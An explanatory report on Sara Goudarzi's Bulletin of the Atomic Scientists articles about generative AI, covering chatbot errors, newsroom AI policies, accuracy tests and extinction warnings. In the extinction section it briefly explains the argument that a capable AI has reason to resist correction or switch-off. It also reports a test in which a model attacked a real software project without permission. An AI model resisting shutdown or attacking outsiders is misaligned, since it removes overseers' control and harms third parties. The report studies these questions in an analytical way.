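# Sara Goudarzi's reporting on generative AI risks for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022 to 2025

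## Sara Goudarzi, the Bulletin and her articles on generative AI

Sara Goudarzi is a science journalist and novelist who edits coverage of disruptive technologies at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a nonprofit magazine and website about man-made threats to humanity. After OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, she wrote a series of articles on how the technology behind it works, what damage it already does, and what to make of company leaders who warn that AI could cause human extinction. Most of these articles are short. The Bulletin has published many more by outside experts, some of whom she quotes or summarises, so readers who want to know her own views have to separate her claims from theirs.

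The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, on its page *Sara Goudarzi*, lists her as associate editor, though she signs as "Disruptive Technologies Editor" in the magazine. She has also written for Scientific American, the New York Times and National Geographic News. She is the author of a novel, *The Almond in the Apricot*, and several children's books, including *Leila's Day at the Pool*.

### The Bulletin and the Doomsday Clock

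Veterans of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs, founded the Bulletin in Chicago in 1945. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) marked its eightieth anniversary on 10 December 2025. The Bulletin's Science and Security Board names Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and scientists from the University of Chicago as founders in *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), although Einstein never worked on the Manhattan Project.

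The Doomsday Clock followed two years later. Midnight stands for apocalypse, and the time left before it shows how close the board thinks humanity is. The board, whose members are experts in the threats the Bulletin covers, sets the Clock every year after consulting a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. The board chooses the time by collective judgement rather than calculating it from data. In January 2023 it moved the Clock to 90 seconds to midnight, largely because of the war in Ukraine. The Clock stood at 89 seconds in 2025, and on 27 January 2026 the board set it at 85, the closest to midnight so far.

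The Bulletin began covering AI late. John Mecklin, its editor-in-chief when Goudarzi's articles appeared, said in 2020 that about 40 percent of the coverage concerned nuclear weapons and another 40 percent climate change. Disruptive technologies came third, as a "threat multiplier of the first two". The remark appears in CJR's *Q&A* (2023), an interview with Mecklin in the Columbia Journalism Review. Mecklin said his policy was to cover threats to civilisation first, so Goudarzi's emphasis on the everyday damage of chatbots is more surprising in the Bulletin than it would be in most magazines.

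Mecklin retired in 2026 after 15 years (Salon, 2026). Sharon Weinberger had taken over by August. That month, *Apply to be a 2026 Bulletin Editorial Fellow* (Mecklin, 2026) invited applications from writers on biosecurity and disruptive technology.

AI had by then become a large enough subject to attract its own funding. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI Power Trip* (2025) announced a year-long project on how AI developers are gaining control of governance, information, energy and the arms industry. The project is supported by the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published the pause letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The project's announced subject is the power of companies, which was also Goudarzi's theme in her review of 2025, although one might expect such a funder to pull the coverage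 towards extinction.

### Generative AI and next-word prediction

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other content from patterns learned in large collections of data. ChatGPT and its rivals produce text using large language models, which engineers train on large amounts of writing to predict what comes next.

Take the unfinished sentence "The Doomsday Clock stands at 85 seconds to". A language model converts these words into numbers and computes from them a probability for every word that could follow. (The actual units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) "Midnight" might get 0.97 and "twelve" 0.01, while tens of thousands of other candidates share the rest. The program picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the sentence and repeats the calculation with the longer text. A paragraph takes a hundred or more such rounds. In symbols, the probability of a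 text of n words is

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the probability of one word given all the words before it.

The probabilities come from training. Engineers run the model over existing text and, at each position, compare its prediction with the word that came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. If "midnight" had a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.69; at 0.97 it falls to about 0.03. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to lower the penalty. To turn the result into a chatbot, companies train it further on sample conversations that people write and on people's ratings of its answers.

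The same example shows how errors arise. Suppose the sentence breaks off earlier, at "The Doomsday Clock stands at". If the training text ends in 2024, it has "90 seconds" after those words many times and "85 seconds" hardly ever, so the model will probably produce 90. The sentence will be as fluent as a correct one, because training rewards the model for matching existing text and doesn't check the Clock itself. A web search can supply the current figure, but it is an addition to the language model.

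In her comment of 30 May 2023, Goudarzi (2023) wrote that language models "predict text based on pattern analysis", without "actual understanding or knowledge", and therefore often make errors. Other journalists described the mechanism in much the same way that spring; *Journalists and AI*, in The Christian Science Monitor, states that chatbots "predict what belongs in a sentence" from what they have learned. Goudarzi's description of prediction is fair, but her claim that the models lack understanding or knowledge is an inference. Engineers train the models to predict text, and a system might acquire something that deserves to be called knowledge by becoming very good at that task. Researchers disagree about whether this happens, and a description of the training cannot settle the question.

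Image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney learn from pictures. A columnist in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, called their method a pastiche of other images. Early systems were known for producing hands with the wrong number of fingers, which the columnist attributed to their lack of any underlying model of physics.

The first chatbot, ELIZA, dates from 1966, and Microsoft launched and shut down a notorious one, Tay, in 2016, as Mathew Ingram recalled in CJR's *ChatGPT, artificial intelligence, and the news* (2023). OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 mainly changed the size of the audience. ChatGPT had more than 100 million users by January 2023, according to Gizmodo, which made it the fastest-growing app up to that time. Most Americans had heard of it within four months of its release, according to *Puncturing some of AI's (so far) hype* (Smalley,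 2023).

Institutions reacted almost as fast. By mid-April 2023 Italy had banned ChatGPT over alleged privacy violations, the Biden administration was considering whether to regulate such tools, and publishers were asking how much OpenAI and others had used their articles as training data. Wired had issued rules on its staff's use of AI, which its global editorial director, Gideon Lichfield, explained to the Bulletin. Vocabulary changed too. The columnist in Communications of the ACM noticed that colleagues who mentioned "artificial intelligence" now almost certainly meant generative AI, while work on protein folding and drug discovery was being overlooked.

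### The articles and their forms

Goudarzi's main articles on the subject run from the month after ChatGPT's release to the end of 2025.

| Date | Title | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2022 | Review of disruptive technologies in 2022 | Annual review |
| April 2023 | *Can journalism resist a chatbot-fueled race to the bottom?* | Reported feature |
| 30 May 2023 | *Another warning from industry leaders on dangers posed by AI* | Short comment |
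| September 2023 | *Popping the chatbot hype balloon* | Magazine explainer |
| Year-end 2023 | *The disruptive technologies year in review* | Annual review |
| November 2024 | *Trump's potential impact on emerging and disruptive technologies* | Expert round-up |
| 11 December 2025 | *Introduction: Disruptive Technology* | Editor's introduction |
| Year-end 2025 | *A year in review: How Big Tech redefined governance and the economy in 2025* | Annual review |

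She gives her own views most directly in the comment of 30 May 2023, a seven-paragraph response to that day's one-sentence warning about extinction from AI. Mecklin told CJR that it was "a short piece" which reported the warning and mentioned that people take different views of the dangers. His interviewer had found it "somewhat skeptical", and the text supports that reading. Several sentences, including the suggestion that it may be time "to put the brakes on", express Goudarzi's own opinion and are not attributed to anyone else. The comment is too short to include much evidence, and she quotes one critic's tweet and cites no research.

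Goudarzi (2023) had more space in her explainer, *Popping the chatbot hype balloon*, which ran to six pages in the Bulletin's bimonthly magazine, and the title already contains a verdict. In the abstract, she divides worries about chatbots into tangible ones, such as bias and misinformation, and existential ones about machines with human-like minds. She then argues that readers can judge these worries better once they understand how chatbots work and how much human labour and data go into them. She concludes that the systems, although innovative, are "hardly the stuff of science fiction". The explainer combines technical description, which readers can check against the research literature, with her view of what the description implies. Both come in the same explanatory tone, so it is easy to miss where her opinion enters.

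The claims in a reported feature come mainly from the people interviewed, but the writer decides whom to call, what to ask and whose words come last. The title of Goudarzi's April 2023 feature also reveals something of her outlook, since it presents a "race to the bottom" as a given and the only question in it is whether journalism can resist.

An expert round-up gives the writer less room for her own views, because specialists make the forecasts while she chooses the experts and the questions. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *artificial intelligence* page lists her round-up on Donald Trump's likely effect on technology among the articles from around the 2024 election. Its predictions are evidence of what her experts expected from his second term, and only indirectly of what she expected.

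The annual reviews are lists of recommended Bulletin articles, with a short summary of each. For 2022, Goudarzi (2022) chose four:

- an essay by the journalist Alan C. Miller on conspiracy theories and democracy
- a three-part package on whether AI will destroy art
- an article on the digital surveillance of women who seek abortions
- an article on Russian and Chinese propaganda about the war in Ukraine

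Only the art package dealt with generative AI. ChatGPT had been public for a month, but the review does not mention it. A year later, in the newsletter announcing her next review, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) wrote that AI had taken up "a generous amount of real estate" on its website. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) told subscribers that her subject for 2025 was the influence of the largest technology companies on government and society.

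Her choices are good evidence of what she considered important each year. Her summaries are weaker evidence of what she believed, because she restates other writers' claims in her own words. In the 2022 review, for instance, she writes that Russia succeeded in spreading its version of the war in former Western colonies. That sentence condenses the article she is recommending, so it would be a mistake to cite it as her own finding.

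In December 2025, *Introduction* (Goudarzi, 2025) opened a group of articles in the anniversary issue. Goudarzi writes that society is at "a pivotal moment" and that misinformation and AI are reshaping it together. One contributor, Abi Olvera, an editorial fellow at the Bulletin, calls for more varied research into AI's risks and benefits, and another, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, finds "nowhere near a consensus view" about the coming decade. Goudarzi attributes to unnamed "others" the complaint that hype distracts from immediate harms, although she had come close to making it herself in May 2023. Her view may have softened, but the change of tone is weak evidence of that, because an editor introducing writers with different opinions has good reason to keep her own in the background.

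A reader can infer even less about her opinions from the rest of the Disruptive Technologies section. Around the 2024 election and in the months after it, the section published a memo in which Walter Scheirer urged Trump to concentrate on "real—not speculative—concerns" about AI, an article by Olvera on how AI could strengthen democracy, and Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero's comparison of AI with the atomic bomb. The Bulletin's leadership also expressed differing views. In May 2023, the month of Goudarzi's sceptical comment, its chief executive co-wrote a Newsweek article headlined "AI Is the Nuclear Bomb of the 21st Century". Mecklin saw no contradiction in this, and told CJR that the Bulletin's staff and contributors had always held "a variety of views—some conflicting".

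## Misinformation, bias and misuse

Goudarzi's reporting on false content starts from a weakness of next-word prediction, which can produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one. Readers tend to take specific, confident prose as a sign that the writer knows the subject. In April 2023 CJR described a case in which a lawyer asked ChatGPT to list academics facing allegations of sexual harassment, and the list included Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University. ChatGPT cited a Washington Post article that does not exist, and Turley said nobody had ever accused him of harassing a student. When the Post asked Microsoft's Bing the same question, Bing repeated the accusation and cited an opinion piece Turley had written about ChatGPT's error.

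### The CNET articles

Goudarzi's own main example is CNET, a technology news site. In her April 2023 feature, she reported that CNET had begun publishing pieces generated entirely by AI tools in November 2022. By January, when the website Futurism reported on the practice, CNET had published more than 70 of them under the byline "CNET Money Staff". Goudarzi reported that 41 contained errors.

CNET's editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, gave the total as 77 short explainers on financial topics, about 1 percent of what the site published in that period. She also described more human work than Goudarzi did, saying that editors wrote the outlines, then expanded and edited the drafts that the company's own AI engine (not ChatGPT) produced. If her account is right, "entirely" is too strong, and human editors share the blame for the errors.

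CNN pointed out that Guglielmo did not say how many of the 77 articles needed correction or how many of the errors were serious. Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* reports that 41 of the 77, or 53 percent, carry correction notices. A reader who had only Goudarzi's figure of "more than 70" articles could calculate a rate of 58 percent.

In one mistake about compound interest, CNET told readers that a deposit of $10,000 at 3 percent would earn them $10,300 in the first year, a line quoted in B&T's *CNET publishes AI written articles*. The balance after a year would be $10,300, but the interest is only $300, so the article overstated the earnings 34-fold. A correct explanation could use the same numbers with a different verb. Either a system that predicts plausible text or a hurried person could easily make this error.

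Most of the errors were less serious. Guglielmo said a small number of articles needed substantial correction, while others had incomplete company names, transposed numbers or vague language. In some notices, CNET said it had replaced phrases that were "not entirely original". All of these cases count equally towards the 53 percent.

CNET also didn't publish a figure for comparable articles by human writers. It audited all the AI explainers after outsiders found factual errors in one of them. If the same editors had checked 77 human-written explainers as carefully and corrected 38, the AI articles would look barely worse than usual, but if they had corrected only 10, the AI articles would look four times as bad. CNET's ordinary correction rate isn't a fair comparison, because it includes only the mistakes that somebody happened to notice. The case does show that human review, which CNET had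 offered as its safeguard, let through faulty text in more than half of the AI articles.

CNET paused the tool. In June 2023 it announced that no story would be written entirely by AI, but it continued to explore using AI for outlines, data analysis and explanatory content, according to The Decoder's *CNET sets new guardrails for AI-generated content* (2023).

### Wired's rules

Goudarzi wrote that CNET's errors prompted Gideon Lichfield to draw up Wired's rules on generative AI. In Nieman Lab's *Wired tells readers what it will use generative AI for* (2023), Lichfield said the question had already been around since ChatGPT's release and called CNET "the accelerant". He told Goudarzi that he wanted writers and editors to know what they were allowed to do, and readers to know what they were getting.

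WIRED does not publish text generated by AI, even a few sentences of boilerplate, unless the use of AI is the point of the story. It also bans editing by AI. Lichfield reasoned that AI lacks the judgement about what is relevant or original needed to cut a 1,200-word story to 900 words. Staff may use AI to suggest headlines, short social media posts and story ideas, and as a research tool if they go back to the original documents. When Goudarzi's article appeared, the magazine also refused to publish AI-generated images. On 22 May 2023 it began to allow them from commissioned artists who contribute substantial creative work of their own, but still not as a replacement for stock photography, because many photographers earn part of their living from it.

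A small experiment strengthened Lichfield's confidence in the policy. He asked ChatGPT which American cities a reporter should visit to write about predictive policing, and then asked for sources. ChatGPT gave him plausible web addresses at local media outlets, all made up. Sarah Scire of Nieman Lab repeated the experiment and got addresses at real outlets, including the Los Angeles Times, but none of them worked. Bing, which could search the web, gave her working links. Web addresses follow regular patterns, so a language model can produce a convincing one for an article that doesn't exist.

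Goudarzi sought an outside opinion from David Karpf, who teaches media and public affairs at George Washington University, and he called Wired's guidelines "the best in class that I've seen so far". He had few others to compare them with, since Scire knew of no earlier official policy at a news outlet when she wrote in March. Karpf was praising the clarity of the rules, so his remark is not evidence that they reduce errors.

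Karpf was also less alarmed than the phrase "race to the bottom" in Goudarzi's title might suggest. Two months earlier, he had compared the furore over ChatGPT with the one over "content farms" in 2009 and 2010 (Ingram, 2023, *Is AI software a partner for journalism or a disaster*). Content farms paid writers very little for articles matched to popular search terms, and seemed likely to be disastrous for journalism but were not. Casey Newton, a technology writer whom Ingram also quoted, thought journalists need not worry about formulaic writing such as health tips, because there are only so many ways to tell readers to exercise, but he worried that the same software could produce large amounts of plausible misinformation.

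Goudarzi's argument was more hopeful than her title. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) summarised it in its newsletter as predicting that the response to generative AI would separate legitimate news organisations from the rest.

### Credible and unreliable sources

In June 2023 Paul Blanchard interviewed Goudarzi for his podcast Media Masters, which billed her as editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. She argued that chatbots threaten journalism because they scrape information without distinguishing credible sources from the rest, which could increase misinformation and public distrust. She also rejected the picture of AI as an impending storm, arguing that people control how they deploy it and can choose to work with it instead of letting it replace them.

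Joan Donovan, research director of Harvard's Shorenstein Center, had made a similar point to the Bulletin that spring. She said AI programs lacked "any way to tell the difference between true and false information", according to CJR. Her team found that an early version of ChatGPT drew on 4chan, a forum full of conspiracy theories, as well as on Reddit and Wikipedia.

The problem can arise at two stages. During training, the penalty for a wrong prediction is the same whether the text comes from an encyclopedia or from 4chan, unless engineers filter the sources or give some of them more weight. Later, a chatbot that searches the web may choose badly among the pages it finds. But a model can also learn signs of reliability from its training text, for example that many sources contradict a rumour. Testing is therefore needed to determine whether chatbots distinguish good sources from bad ones.

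### Tests of chatbots' answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest such tests with the BBC and reported it in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" Journalists rated 2,709 of a possible 2,760 answers (one broadcaster worked in two languages), without knowing which assistant had written each one. They looked at accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and any slant that the assistant had added to a source. They classed an inaccuracy as "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader.

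The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of the answers. Sourcing issues were the most common (31 percent), followed by accuracy (20 percent) and context (14 percent).

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Without Gemini, the overall figure falls from 45 to about 34 percent. The four assistants had similar rates of accuracy problems, at 18 to 22 percent. The headline of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), goes too far in applying "misrepresent" to the whole 45 percent, which includes answers whose only serious fault was a missing or irrelevant link.

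Several of the errors resemble those Goudarzi had described. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini treated a satirical Radio France segment as a factual source. Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. In another answer, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death.

The raters had a stake in the results because they worked for organisations that want more control over how AI companies use their content. They also asked each assistant to use their own broadcaster's material where possible, which few users do and which may have caused some of the sourcing problems. As with CNET, there was no human comparison, and the EBU and BBC acknowledge that all media organisations occasionally make such errors. Other design choices probably made the test easier than real use. The broadcasters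 lifted the technical blocks that normally keep assistants from accessing their articles, and they chose the questions well in advance, so fewer questions concerned fast-moving news.

The assistants were already improving in the BBC's own part of the test, where the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51 percent in December 2024 to 37 percent about six months later. Accuracy problems fell only from 31 to 25 percent, which could be due to chance with 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. The models have also changed a good deal since the test, when ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o.

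A newer test compared chatbots with search engines. NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. One was "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", about a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had shelled. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reported that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reported that the chatbots failed to challenge them in 12 of 180 answers, or 7 percent. Search engines failed on 18 of 120 result pages, or 15 percent. NPR counted a page as a failure only if its relevant links offered nothing but false information. The AI summaries above search results did worse than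 the links. Google disputed the method and called the queries "rare".

These results count against the claim that chatbots don't distinguish between sources at all, at least for the chatbots of 2026. Chatbots seem to distinguish best where journalists have already done the checking. Abu-Fadel also described research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, in which models rejected 93 percent of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76 percent of those that no certified fact-checker had addressed. If chatbots weaken the news organisations that do this work, as Goudarzi feared, their answers may get worse.

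Chatbots still make less dramatic mistakes. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and analysed their answers to 22 of them. The charity reported in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* that many answers were accurate and that none repeated the core misinformation behind its more sensitive questions. But some models presented outdated information as current, or gave a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. People who rely on such answers may misunderstand their rights or benefits.

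### Bias, personal data and human labour

In the abstract of *Popping the chatbot hype balloon*, Goudarzi (2023) named misinformation as a tangible concern, along with chatbots replicating existing biases and discrimination "at scale" and harvesting personal data.

Models replicate bias because of how they are trained. If a nurse is "she" in nine out of ten sentences that a model learns from, the model will give "she" a probability of about 0.9. A program that always picks the most likely word will then write "she" every time, making the output more skewed than the data. Further training can reduce such effects. Many organisations use the same few models, so a biased model could affect applicants to every firm that uses it to sort applications, whereas a prejudiced recruiter affects applicants to only one firm. Lichfield also gave bias as a reason for Wired's ban on AI text. Researchers can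 study how much discrimination results by submitting applications that are identical except for the applicant's name.

Harvesting personal data can do harm even when a chatbot makes no mistakes, because an accurate answer may expose something a person wanted to keep private. Italian officials, who had banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, later said it could return if it met certain requirements.

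Goudarzi listed human labour among the things readers need to understand to judge the harms, not as one of the harms. Knowing about it helps correct the idea that these systems taught themselves. It doesn't show how capable they are, because people also learn from other people's writing and corrections, and some surpass their teachers.

### Misuse and corporate power

Goudarzi wrote about misuse before chatbots became her main subject. In the introduction to her 2022 review, she gave three examples of her own of technology's negative effects: the spread of misinformation and disinformation, the unauthorised use of art by AI, and surveillance that governments might use to track and help prosecute women who seek abortions.

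The complaint about art is that companies train image generators on existing pictures, often without asking the artists, and that the generators can then compete with those artists for work. "Unauthorised" means only that the artists gave no permission. Artists and the image library Getty Images have gone to court over whether the law required that permission.

The surveillance example has little to do with generative AI. Goudarzi recommended an article about a report by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group. The Bulletin first published the article before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade in June 2022. The danger came from a change in the law, which could let police use existing surveillance tools against people whose conduct had been legal. Her "might" was appropriate because the article was a warning and did not count prosecutions.

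The same review gives a reason to doubt that chatbots will add much to misinformation. Goudarzi noted that about two-thirds of Republicans suspected fraud in the 2020 presidential election, a belief that spread before ChatGPT existed. Russia promoted its account of the war in Ukraine through influencers, spam services and partnerships with media organisations. Generative AI makes false text easier to produce, but this matters less if propagandists already have plenty of text and lack an audience willing to believe it.

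By 2024 she was paying more attention to who controls the technology. Two days after that year's presidential election, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) sent subscribers her round-up of expert opinion on what the new Trump administration would mean for AI, drones, and online misinformation and disinformation. The same newsletter promoted an article by Steven Feldstein on whether technology magnates dominate nation-states or people exaggerate their influence.

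Her review of 2025 was closer to the first answer. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) introduced it by stating that Big Tech's influence on governmental bodies, and its integration with them, had become "abundantly clear". The accompanying photograph showed Trump and Mark Zuckerberg at a White House dinner for business and technology leaders in September 2025. The dinner is evidence of access, but demonstrating influence would require identifying decisions that the government would have made differently without the companies.

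Companies' control over their own products is easier to document. NewsGuard found that chatbots declined to answer 31 percent of its questions about the news in August 2024 and none a year later, after they gained web search. It linked this change to a rise in false answers, as the EBU and BBC reported. Developers can change how often a chatbot declines to answer, which supports what Goudarzi said on Media Masters about human control. The EBU and its members have asked European and national regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity.

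The Bulletin covered corporate power at greater length in The AI Power Trip, a project it announced in October 2025. The announcement does not carry Goudarzi's byline, so the project is evidence of the magazine's interests but not direct evidence of hers. The Future of Life Institute, which funded the project, has had close ties to Elon Musk, one of the people such a project would need to examine. In April 2023, CJR reported that Musk's foundation was the institute's largest donor and had provided more than 80 percent of its operating budget. That figure is more than two years older than the project, and it does not show that Musk or the institute influenced the coverage.

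## Extinction warnings and present harms

Goudarzi took up the question of how far to trust technology executives' warnings about AI on 30 May 2023, the day the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the extinction statement. The statement called for making reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto and a pioneer of neural networks. The statement has only 22 words because the signatories disagreed about what the threat might look like and how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's executive director, said that a long list of remedies "dilutes the message", according to CJR.

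The pause letter of March 2023, with its request for a six-month halt, had been more specific. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed it, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". Goudarzi (2023) mentioned both warnings in her comment. (She gave the letter's threshold as "ChatGPT-4" instead of GPT-4, confusing the chatbot with the model underneath it, but nothing in her argument depends on this.)

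Her argument has five premises:

1. AI's present harms are obvious, while extinction is hypothetical.
2. The gravest warnings often come from the people building the technology.
3. People control AI, so builders who fear it could stop.
4. The loudest voices may not describe current systems clearly.
5. Language models predict text without understanding it and are poor at innovating.

Goudarzi reaches no firm conclusion. She suggests that either the people building AI are right to fear it and should slow down, or they are unreliable sources on what it can do. She interviewed none of the signatories, so nobody answers her question of why they keep improving a technology they fear. The only outside critic she quotes is Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington.

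### Hypothetical risks

Goudarzi's "obvious effects" include copyright disputes, plagiarism, political influence, misinformation and bias. She contrasts them with "hypothetical, science fictionish possibilities", such as systems that develop human-like capabilities and use them for malign ends. But a hypothetical event can be likely or unlikely, and the Bulletin has warned for eighty years about full-scale nuclear war, which is also hypothetical.

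*Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to a Nature editorial that dismissed talk of an AI doomsday, argues that a terrible enough outcome deserves attention even if it is unlikely. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. But nobody can measure that probability, and any invented probability can look alarming if the disaster is large enough. The available estimates are opinions, such as those in a survey of machine learning researchers cited in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The median respondent gave a 5 percent probability to outcomes such as extinction if AI reaches human-level intelligence.

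Goudarzi's phrase "malign ends" also leaves out most of the case for concern. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes to extinction, neither of which requires a malicious machine. In the first, people misuse AI, for instance to develop biological weapons. In the second, a very capable system pursues a goal that its makers specified badly, so it does what they asked for but not what they wanted. Whatever its goal, the system has a reason to resist correction, because it cannot achieve that goal if someone switches it off. If it has also become much better than people at planning and persuasion, they may be unable to stop it. A sceptic can reject several of these steps, including the assumption that future systems will pursue goals so single-mindedly.

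In *A moment of historic danger* (2024), the Bulletin's Science and Security Board, which sets the Doomsday Clock, called the risk "highly contested." The board reasoned that AI can pose a physical threat only if it is linked to devices that change the physical world. But a program connected to the internet can also persuade or pay people to act for it.

In July 2026, a model attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI (2026) reported in October that the attack had caused no real-world harm. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers had given the models open internet access and disabled some safety filters. The incident is evidence that a model can act against outsiders without permission, but a failed attack on one project is very little evidence about the probability of extinction.

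### Warnings from the people who build AI

Goudarzi was right that such warnings "often" come from the people building AI, but many of the signatories had no AI company to promote. Swoboda and colleagues point to the academics, politicians, philanthropists and members of civil society among them. Hinton had left Google that month to speak freely. Yoshua Bengio, another leading computer scientist, signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement.

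The executives did have an interest in the warning, since describing their product as enormously powerful also advertises it. A reader can reasonably give their word less weight, but has to judge the truth of the warning on other evidence. Their interest is also less clear than Bender's criticism suggests. As Swoboda and colleagues note, tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, and a company that talks about extinction may bring regulation on itself. The same caution applies to the Swoboda paper, because co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

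Goudarzi had criticised AI's builders for sounding the alarm about their own work. A week after her comment appeared, Mike Laws asked John Mecklin, in an email interview for CJR, whether those builders were any different from the Bulletin's founders, who had worked on the atomic bomb. Mecklin replied that he saw no discontinuity. He said Goudarzi had "merely noted" that AI was already causing significant problems and that some observers wondered whether warnings about the future were meant to distract from efforts to regulate those problems. He added that the recent warnings would be useful if they led governments to take AI's dangers seriously.

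Mecklin's defence applies to the paragraph about Bender, but not to Goudarzi's own question about why builders release something they fear. He also did not say whether the comparison was fair. It fits Hinton well, since he is a scientist who helped to create a technology and then left his employer to warn about it, but it fits Altman less well because he was still selling the product. Even so, the Bulletin's history is a reason not to treat a builder's warning as suspect in itself, since people who have built a dangerous technology may understand it better than anyone else.

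### Competition and slowing down

Artificial intelligence "isn't a natural disaster, like a tsunami", Goudarzi wrote, and if it worries its makers, perhaps they should slow down. The Bulletin similarly describes its own outlook as a belief that "because humans created them, we can control them". The people behind the pause letter evidently agreed, since two months earlier they had asked laboratories to pause, which was close to what Goudarzi suggested. Altman had not signed the letter, so it was fair to put her question to him.

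The argument is weakest where it moves from what people can do together to what one company can do alone. Suppose two laboratories would both rather stop than race, but each would most like to continue alone and least like to stop alone. Each then does better by continuing, whatever its rival does, so both race. An executive could therefore sign the extinction statement sincerely and still keep developing AI. Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, quotes Hinton on the commercial version of this problem: Google "can't just let Bing take over from Google search".

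Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has since tried slowing down alone. In November 2026 he announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment (how well a system's behaviour matches human values and intentions) and that no incident had prompted it. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) adds that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

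The delay supports Goudarzi's claim that builders have a choice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". But he rejects a complete stop as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also blamed commercial incentives for "a race to the bottom".

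A worried AI developer in a race would give these reasons, but so would one looking for an excuse to continue. A six-week delay is a real concession if, as Amodei says, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16 percent that day, so its investors did not seem to mind, although other news may have moved the price. A delay that sets a company back is better evidence of sincerity than a signature, but sincere people can still be wrong about extinction.

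### Hype and clear description

Like Goudarzi, the AI developer Amodei (2026) doubts the loudest voices in the debate about AI risk. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he recalls that during 2023 and 2024 "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top." But he was thinking mainly of sensationalist social media accounts, while Goudarzi was writing about people who create the technology.

Jascha Bareis, a researcher at the University of Fribourg, examined those people more directly by looking for recurring metaphors and stories in the web pages of six chatbots, public statements by 17 prominent technology figures, and 86 New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024. OpenAI invited users to "Ask me anything!", which presented a text predictor as a source of knowledge. Elon Musk called ChatGPT "scary good" within days of its release. Altman said that AI's benefits could be "so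 unbelievably good that it's hard for me to even imagine".

These examples bear out Goudarzi's suspicion that prominent people described the systems badly, but journalists were also responsible. Bareis found that the New York Times used the language of battle more than the chief executives did. Google's Sundar Pichai told the newspaper that talk of a "race" sometimes concerned him.

Bareis also argues that the two open letters drew attention away from misinformation and the concentration of power. His method cannot establish this, because he chose the figures for their prominence and did not count how much coverage present harms received before and after the letters. He quotes the pause letter's question about "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The same passage also includes questions about whether machines should flood information channels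 with propaganda and whether to automate fulfilling jobs. The extinction statement fits his description better, since it mentions no present harms. People exaggerated what chatbots could do in 2023, but that doesn't show what later systems might do.

### Innovation

The last premise of Goudarzi's comment, that language models "aren't very good at innovating", has held up least well. She wrote it directly before describing how the models predict text. It was a reasonable judgement of ChatGPT in May 2023, but neither weakness at innovating nor a lack of understanding follows from the training method.

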